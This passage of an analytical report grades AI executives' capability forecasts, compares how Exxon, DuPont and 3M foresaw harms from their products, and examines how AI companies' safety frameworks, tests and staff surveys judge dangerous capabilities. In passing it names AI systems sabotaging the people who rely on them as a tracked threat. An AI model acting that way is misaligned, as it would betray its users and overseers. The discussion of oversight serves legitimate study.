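| April 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | AI "probably" does "maybe half the development" on one project | April 2026 | No grade: too hedged, and no figures |
| October 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | An AI researcher at the level of an intern | September 2026 | No grade: no agreed test |

The grade for Amodei's claim about code depends on whose code he meant, which he did not specify. If he meant everybody's, his claim was far off. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reports that Google put its share of AI-generated code at more than 25 per cent in late 2024, and that Microsoft's chief executive estimated 20 to 30 per cent for some of its projects in April 2025.

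The claim is closer to true if he meant Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of its code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the 90 per cent prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

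Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked Amodei's claim a little over seven months after he made it. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the group estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code on a minority of teams but only around half across the company, counting lines that engineers had merged into shared programs. Including scripts that people ran once and threw away would bring the share closer to 90 per cent.

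Redwood's writer took "three to six months" to mean a 65 per cent chance that it would happen within six. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score for this forecast is 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 per cent. The writer, who had been sceptical, claimed a little over one "bit" of credit against him, meaning that the writer's forecast would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei's did. But this is a single forecast, and Amodei never stated the 65 per cent.

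Amodei correctly forecast that AI would write a growing share of code, but he expected it to reach 90 per cent too early. Daring Fireball's blogger had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes, without a count to support it, that AI might well be writing 90 per cent of all new lines of code. By 3 November 2026, Anthropic was saying that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's new code, according to a headline in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026). If Redwood's estimate was right, Anthropic reached 90 per cent between about one and fourteen months after Amodei's deadline.

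That error is large for a six-month forecast, though small by the standards of Bell Labs or PARC. The 30 per cent margin that Mullins gave RAND's forecasts would have allowed Amodei less than two extra months.

The forecast also implies less about how useful AI would be than it appears to. Redwood's writer guessed that engineers in a company where AI wrote 90 per cent of the code would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Amodei himself had said that people would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

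OpenAI aimed to build a research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Altman described these as internal goals and warned that OpenAI might miss them. Interns do anything from running other people's experiments to writing a paper, so an outsider cannot say whether OpenAI succeeded without a test that the company and its critics had accepted in advance.

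### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic put its most ambitious forecast in writing in March 2025, in AI policy advice to the White House science office. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and defined this partly as the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic was the only AI company known to have an official date of this kind. Redwood Research adds that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

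Anthropic has a reasonable case for having forecast AI's progress in mathematics well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, one of its mathematicians, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A computer had checked the proof in the language Lean, and the next day the community that maintains Lean certified it as correct.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on ordinary office tasks from its own staff's work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The result counts against Amodei as well as Musk, because although a Nobel laureate might also fail that test, Amodei had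 told the think tank that such systems would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer.

Amodei's spoken forecast was also later than his company's written one. He told the think tank that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive in two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Someone that confident of their arrival by March 2029 could easily think it less likely than not by early 2027. The company did not express that doubt in its advice to the White House the same month.

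Other forecasts are not due yet. In January 2025 Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, and Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* summarises several forecasts Clark made in May 2026. He expected AI and people to make a Nobel prize-winning discovery together within 12 months, and companies run entirely by AI to be earning millions of dollars within 18 months. The forecast about companies will be easy enough to check, but the one about a discovery may not be, since Nobel committees often wait decades before rewarding a discovery.

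Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", although he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would be. He recalls that in 2019 he and his colleagues at OpenAI expected people to be chatting with AI and coding with its help within about five years. Their later actions are consistent with this recollection. They published their scaling laws in January 2020, and several of them left at the end of that year to start a company based on those laws. An error of two years would be excellent in a forecast made in 2019 for five years ahead, but in a forecast made in 2025 for 2027, it would be as long as the whole forecast period.

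### Outsiders were often late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier tournaments. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts in the field 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

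The institute highlighted this question, one of 172 in the tournament, because the result was so surprising, so it exaggerates how badly the forecasters did overall. The experts did a little better than the superforecasters, which suggests that knowing the field helped.

The institute has since set up a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These famous mathematical problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize. The event came in 2026. That does not make the forecast wrong, but if the experts had spread the 60 per cent evenly over the period, they would have given each year a chance of only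 about 4 per cent.

Sutskever had been years too early in expecting AI to prove a long-standing theorem by 2020, but the panel's experts look too late.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. The survey used a measure from METR, an organisation that estimates the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the panel was still answering, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths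 of the rise that the median expert expected by December had therefore happened within 18 days.

The panel has raised its expectations. Its members rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among members who answered both surveys, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters who took all the evidence into account would be as likely to revise downwards as upwards, so a run of upward revisions would suggest that they had started too low. A single revision is only weak evidence of this, and about three-quarters of the panel changed their rating by no more than a point.

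The panel expects AGI decades later than Anthropic does. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance implied by a median date of 2050 gives a chance of roughly 40 per cent by that year.

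Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic's covers only most disciplines. The panel's question also can't resolve until a majority of experts agree, which may take time. Questions about future opinion have already led to an error. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the panel, treated guesses about what panellists would later conclude as probabilities of the events themselves. The institute corrected this after readers objected.

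Outsiders who extended a trend came closer, but their forecasts were also a little low. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and by about 14 points a year after that. Anyone who had extended the older trend would have badly underestimated later scores.

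Claude Fable 5.2 then beat the newer trend as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from any of several leading models of 2024 and early 2025 gives a score of about 167 to 169, so Fable was roughly four to six months ahead of the trend. Epoch's staff warn that this is a single data point.

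### Why insiders expect more

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by 2030.

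The comparison is not quite even. According to a detailed Korean summary, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 1,334 employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The 10,980 members of the public had one, and 12 to 21 per cent of them chose it, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Counting them as people who did not expect a discovery would have lowered the 39 per cent to between 31 and 34. When the polling company asked a new sample in September, the figure had risen to 44 per cent. Anthropic says that its employees' answers are not a company forecast.

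The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so ignorance of current models can't be the main cause of the gap. Anthropic's employees may also have private information about upcoming models. In April 2026, those who had used Mythos had a much better idea than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of what METR was about to find. But such knowledge helps most with forecasts a few months ahead, and Amodei still misjudged how much of his own company's code AI would be writing by September 2025.

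Sacher and colleagues think differences in experience of using AI help explain the gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the employees said it let them finish a task in a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. But most of the employees work at a software company with unusually good access to AI, and what they have learned there may not apply in a hospital or on a building site.

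Selection probably explains part of the gap as well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought AI would soon be very important and that OpenAI was not taking this seriously enough, and people who agree with them are more likely to apply to Anthropic. In Google's prediction markets, new employees were among the most optimistic traders. Anthropic could learn how much of the gap is due to selection by asking recruits the same questions in their first week and again a year later, after they have worked with unreleased models.

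Money is a weaker explanation for the employees' answers than for their leaders' speeches. An employee gains almost nothing by exaggerating in an internal poll, although people who own shares in a company may talk themselves into believing in it. Many of these employees were also predicting that AI could do most of their own jobs. A chief executive's public forecast can help attract investors, customers and recruits. Redwood's writer thinks Amodei had an incentive to imply that AI was progressing fast and that his prediction had come true. The writer is less worried that the prediction was wrong than that Amodei was reluctant to admit it.

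Leaders also have political reasons to predict that powerful AI will arrive soon, because an earlier date makes their policy advice more urgent. Anthropic sent its forecast to the White House as advice, and Amodei argued in his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that limits on exporting advanced chips were essential.

Some of these forecasts are also partly plans. Altman called his an internal goal. A company can raise the share of its code that AI writes by telling engineers to use AI wherever possible, and Redwood suggests that some of the AI-written code at Anthropic came from staff doing this to learn the tools. Chip makers, by contrast, could not meet Moore's forecast just by changing how they worked, and anyone could check it by counting the components on a chip.

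The companies' spending is better evidence of what their leaders believe. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. Companies would be unlikely to buy so many chips if they expected AI to stop improving or customers to lose interest. But they would need most of the same chips whether they expected powerful AI in 2027 or in 2030, so the purchases are weak evidence of whether they believe the dates they give in public.

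## Have companies foreseen the dangers of their own products?

A chief executive has little reason to publish, or even ask for, a forecast that a product will hurt people, because it may attract lawsuits instead of investors. The best evidence about such forecasts therefore comes from documents that companies did not write for the public. Researchers have studied in unusual detail those of Exxon, the oil company that merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

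### Exxon's scientists project the warming

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the company's management committee a graph in which carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the accuracy of the company's projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They used all the internal documents on global warming they could find in public archives, 32 dating from 1977 to 2002, and 72 peer-reviewed papers that the company's scientists wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014.

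Twelve of these documents, seven internal memos and five papers, projected future temperatures from stated levels of carbon dioxide. Some covered several scenarios, so together they contained 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside work.

A projection of warming can be wrong because the scientists misjudged the climate, or because they misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Supran and colleagues used one test that counts both kinds of error and one that tries to remove the second. The first compares projected and measured warming per decade, from the year of the document to 2019 in most cases. The second compares the warming produced by a given amount of extra heating. For carbon dioxide, the extra heating in watts per square metre is

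Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(*p*′/*p*)

where *p* is the concentration at the start and *p*′ the concentration later. If carbon dioxide rises from 340 to 410 parts per million, the extra heating is about 1 watt per square metre. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.5°C over the same period. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so at that rate it would bring about 1.85°C of warming. A projection passed either test if its difference from the observations was within the statistical uncertainty.

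Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario, gives ten out of 12 for the first test and nine out of 12 for the second. The published range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these different ways of counting. A projection with wide error bars passes more easily, and the two graphs that failed the first test had no error bars.

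The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 100 per cent for a perfect match and below zero for a projection that does worse than assuming no change. The average score was 67 per cent on the first test, and 72 per cent for the models Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves. The earliest projection, which Black presented to managers in 1977, was the worst. It correctly predicted warming but overestimated the amount, and scored −49 per cent on the second test.

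The scientists also estimated when people would be able to tell human-caused warming from natural variation. Across ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985, the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The United Nations' panel of climate scientists announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

But Exxon's scientists did not foresee more than other scientists did. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19°C of warming per decade, with a skill score of 69 per cent. Donald Wuebbles, who worked with Exxon-funded scientists in the 1980s, said he was not surprised by what the company knew, because other people who had examined the issue knew it too (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*). Even so, Exxon knew enough that it could not claim ignorance.

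### What Exxon told the public

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Exxon's scientists were only slightly less certain than outsiders, and all their projections ruled out zero human-caused warming. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection had put the temperature difference at 1.3°C.

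ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". According to Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them*, he said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers publicly available. He also accused critics of presenting "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company sent its statement before the study came out and did not address the details.

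Spitler was right that Exxon did not hide its science from other scientists. But the main complaint is that its executives told everyone else the science was unreliable, and a list of journal articles is no defense against that. A projection shows only what the scientists thought, so the executives may have sincerely distrusted the models, but they could still have said that the company's own researchers disagreed with them.

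Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. Both have advised lawyers in climate cases, and Oreskes has done paid work for a law firm that is suing ExxonMobil, although the firm says she worked 3.5 hours, in 2017. Their data and code are public, so anyone can check the scores. Their interests are a better reason to be cautious about their claims on the company's motives than about the scores.

Courts have not settled the matter either. Anderson (2020), a lawyer for ExxonMobil, told another court that a New York judge had ruled for the company in December 2019 in a case brought by the state's attorney general. That case was about what the company had told investors. In October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard arguments about whether a suit by Boulder, Colorado, could go ahead. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could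 decide what happens to more than two dozen similar claims.

### DuPont and 3M keep their results private

Exxon's scientists were forecasting harm that was mostly decades away, whereas DuPont and 3M had test results on animals and their own workers. The two companies made most of America's PFAS, a family of chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down. DuPont used one of them, which it called C8, to make Teflon.

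*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 company documents from 1961 to 2006, which the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained by suing DuPont. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found that C8 was "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose each of a closely related chemical, and both died two days later.

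A survey of DuPont workers around 1980 recorded eight pregnancies, and two of the babies had eye defects. Researchers had seen eye changes in the fetuses of rats exposed to C8. Eight pregnancies are far too few to establish a cause, but the similarity to the rat findings was a good reason to investigate and warn people. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but presented this as a precaution. In 1981 it told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects" caused by C8 at DuPont.

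DuPont also made it easier for itself not to recognize the danger. In 1978 its doctor found that raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, were nearly four times as common among exposed workers as among others. The company had two laboratories examine the samples, used the looser of their two definitions of "normal", and decided that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

Since 1976 American law has required chemical companies to report substantial risks to the government. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency pursued DuPont for failing to report what it knew about C8. DuPont settled by paying $10.25 million and funding $6.2 million in environmental projects, together less than 2 per cent of what the chemical brought in each year.

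Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew about the toxicity 40 years before public health researchers did. They count from 1970 to 2011, when an independent panel began to link C8 to human illnesses, including kidney and testicular cancer. That exaggerates the gap, because it compares early results in animals with later results in people. Outside researchers published evidence of liver damage in animals in the 1980s, and 3M's medical director reported in 1980 that workers had chemicals like C8 in their blood. But the companies kept the reports of birth defects and many of the animal results in their files for decades.

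### DuPont gives up CFCs

DuPont behaved very differently over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap, non-toxic gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. It was the world's largest producer, but the warning came from two chemists at the University of California, Irvine. In 1974 they proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

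Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while lobbying against regulation. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding that work in the early 1980s, when official estimates of future ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules.

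In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much larger than anyone had expected. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their finding, and by September DuPont was publicly calling for a worldwide limit. The company still saw no immediate danger and cited models that predicted no significant change in total ozone for at least several decades.

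Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC production. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study. Later that month an expert panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. McFarland and Steed recommended ending nearly all production, and in less than a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

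DuPont's forecasts about ozone were therefore much worse than Exxon's about warming, yet DuPont was the company that gave up its product. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had in effect made the decision in 1986, and that money had a lot to do with it. The main CFCs were no longer very profitable. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that price while they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs everywhere. The replacement effect did not hold DuPont back, because regulation was going to end the old profits anyway.

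The decision still carried risks. Steed told the Los Angeles Times that a promising substitute for one CFC solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). DuPont also continued to resist a fast timetable, testifying in January 1990 that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group's archive. *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that less than two years later, after new evidence of ozone loss, the company chose 1996 as its own deadline.

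### Knowing, acting and disclosing

A company can fail to know about a danger, fail to act on it, or fail to disclose it, and one failure does not imply the others. DuPont did not know what CFCs did to ozone until outsiders discovered it. Exxon's scientists knew about warming and published much of what they knew, but the company kept expanding a business that caused it and misled the public about the science. DuPont and 3M knew enough about C8 to protect some of their workers, but did not tell those workers why.

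A company's failure to act on what it foresaw is sometimes its easiest failure to understand. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs to the same customers, and their cost was a small part of the price of a refrigerator, but Exxon had no comparable replacement for oil. Kodak's forecasts about film were accurate too, but Kodak stood to lose by ignoring them, whereas most of the damage from warming falls on people outside Exxon. None of this excuses Exxon's public statements, because it could have described its own models honestly without a substitute for oil.

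Companies found it harder to stay silent about dangers that outside scientists could study. Academics could measure ozone and temperature themselves, but few were studying PFAS, and until at least 1990 they could not buy the labelled C8 they needed to trace it through the body. Regulation also mattered, but passing a law was not enough. The EPA later accused DuPont of breaking a 1976 law that the company had helped to draft. DuPont handled both C8 and CFCs, so its general character cannot explain the difference between those cases. Three cases are too few to say which of the other differences mattered most.

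They also cannot show how often companies foresee harm and hide it. Lawsuits expose the worst cases. Bilott was looking for evidence against DuPont, and Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because it had attacked climate science. A company that finds a danger early and drops the product is rarely sued, so its files rarely become public. The toxic solvent that Steed mentioned is one such case, and it became public only because he told a reporter. Other companies may have concealed dangers that nobody has discovered, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

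Exxon's scientists also had an easier forecasting problem than a company whose technology changes quickly. Warming follows well-understood physics over decades, and fairly simple climate models were enough to project it. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the harm a new system could do, and they may have only months to find out.

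## How do AI companies judge whether their models are dangerous, and how have those judgements held up?

AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning those that could help cause severe harm, such as advanced hacking or assisting with biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and describes how the company will test for them. A threshold is a level of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

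### From a threat to a safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. The three companies use different terms for much the same five steps, and only the third is mainly measurement.

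| Step | What the company does | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Chooses which kinds of harm to test for | A forecast of how AI could cause a catastrophe |
| Threshold | Decides how much ability is too much | A forecast of what people could do with that ability |
| Test | Sets tasks, runs trials, surveys staff | Measurement, and staff opinion where the tests are too easy |
| Margin | Acts before a model reaches the threshold | A forecast of how fast the ability will grow before the next test |
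| Safeguards | Decides how much protection is enough | A forecast of what attackers and rivals will do, and executives' opinion |

Anthropic names four threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that sabotage the people who rely on them, and AI that automates research. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's list has no threshold for hacking, although hacking was the reason it restricted a model in April 2026. Anthropic tests for hacking and adds safeguards against it, but readers of its policy could not have known in advance what test result would lead it to hold a model back.

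A model meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It meets the threshold for new weapons if it could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Companies cannot test for this directly, because they would have to let volunteers build a weapon. They use substitutes, such as exam questions or trials that compare people planning laboratory work with and without the model's help. Someone then has to estimate how much a model that does well on these substitutes would help a real attacker.

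Many tests have also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI can complete, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. When a model passes nearly every test, a company has to rely on the judgement of its staff.

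The margin is the most obvious forecast of the five. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a company tests for it every *t* months, it grows between tests by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a company tests its models every six months and acts when one reaches a third of the dangerous level. That margin is just enough if the ability being tested doubles every four months, because it then grows 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times, between tests. If the ability doubles every three months, it grows fourfold, and a model that narrowly passed one test would reach the dangerous level in under five months, more than five weeks before the next test.

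Anthropic has admitted that it cannot make this forecast well. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer, measured by how much it scaled up its models. In October 2024, it conceded that it had designed some of its tests using observation and rough guesses instead of that buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). In the same update, it lengthened the gap between tests from three months to six, because it had finished one round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. For an ability that doubles every four months, the longer gap raises the margin needed from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold.

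Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also analyses the risks separately when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks. These extra analyses shorten the gap between assessments, provided that staff notice when the risks have increased.

The last step is a decision by executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises and the company's leaders decide. One critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the policy "isn't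 much of a commitment". Outside analysts concluded in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google DeepMind also still relied on its own judgement.

Forecasts about rivals now matter more than before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. One remaining commitment to delay applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model.

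### Asking the staff

By early 2026 most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for its models. To decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so the survey did not distinguish employees who thought the chance was 45 per cent from those who thought it was zero.

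Five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people hard. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk, so any mistakes that understated the risk would have gone uncorrected. Anthropic also revealed in the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to rule the danger in or out, and asked staff about abilities "we don't expect to see".

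METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for different reasons. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, although the evidence Anthropic relied on could not have shown a mistake.

METR distrusts such surveys because of an experiment it ran in early 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would save them 24 per cent of their time. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had saved them about 20 per cent.

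A second trial, which began in August 2025, is harder to interpret. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for ten programmers who returned from the first trial, and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones. Neither result was clearly different from zero. But many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants admitted withholding some tasks. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial was therefore missing the tasks on which AI saved the most time, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. The first trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, but it cannot be used to correct a survey from 2026.

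People who know about the first trial seem to give lower estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 as of March 2025 and by 2 as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group.

Anthropic employees who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, reported a larger productivity gain, of about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that figure and calls for an outside party to interview staff. METR had recommended larger samples, but Redwood's paper favours a few employees who understand exactly what "speed-up" means over a representative group. A large sample reduces chance errors, but it doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as confusing faster work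 with faster progress. The drawback of Redwood's approach is that employees who think a lot about AI forecasting may share the same expectations.

In informal emoji polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both could be true if AI speeds up only part of a project. For example, a project might take five weeks of a researcher's work and five weeks of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the researcher 12 times faster but doesn't shorten the wait, the project takes about 5.4 weeks instead of ten, which is about 1.85 times as fast.

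### Ten weeks in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic worries about automated research because faster progress in AI would bring every other danger sooner. Under its current policy, the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly causing much of the increase.

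In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years of gains in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, together they bring a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling how much researchers get done would not be enough, because progress does not rise in proportion to effort.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement |
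|---|---|
| 10 February | Opus 4.6 has not crossed the threshold, but ruling it out takes assessments "more subjective than we would like" |
| April | Mythos Preview is ahead of trend, for reasons other than AI speeding up research |
| August | AI is speeding up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 speeds up research "in line with current trends" |
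| 2 November | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects of future models |

The last two judgements are compatible because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the company's overall pace. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) defends the use of expectations, arguing that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus for investors, where a company could be sued for leaving out risks. That makes it more believable than most statements about a product's power. But the forecast is too vague to grade because Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

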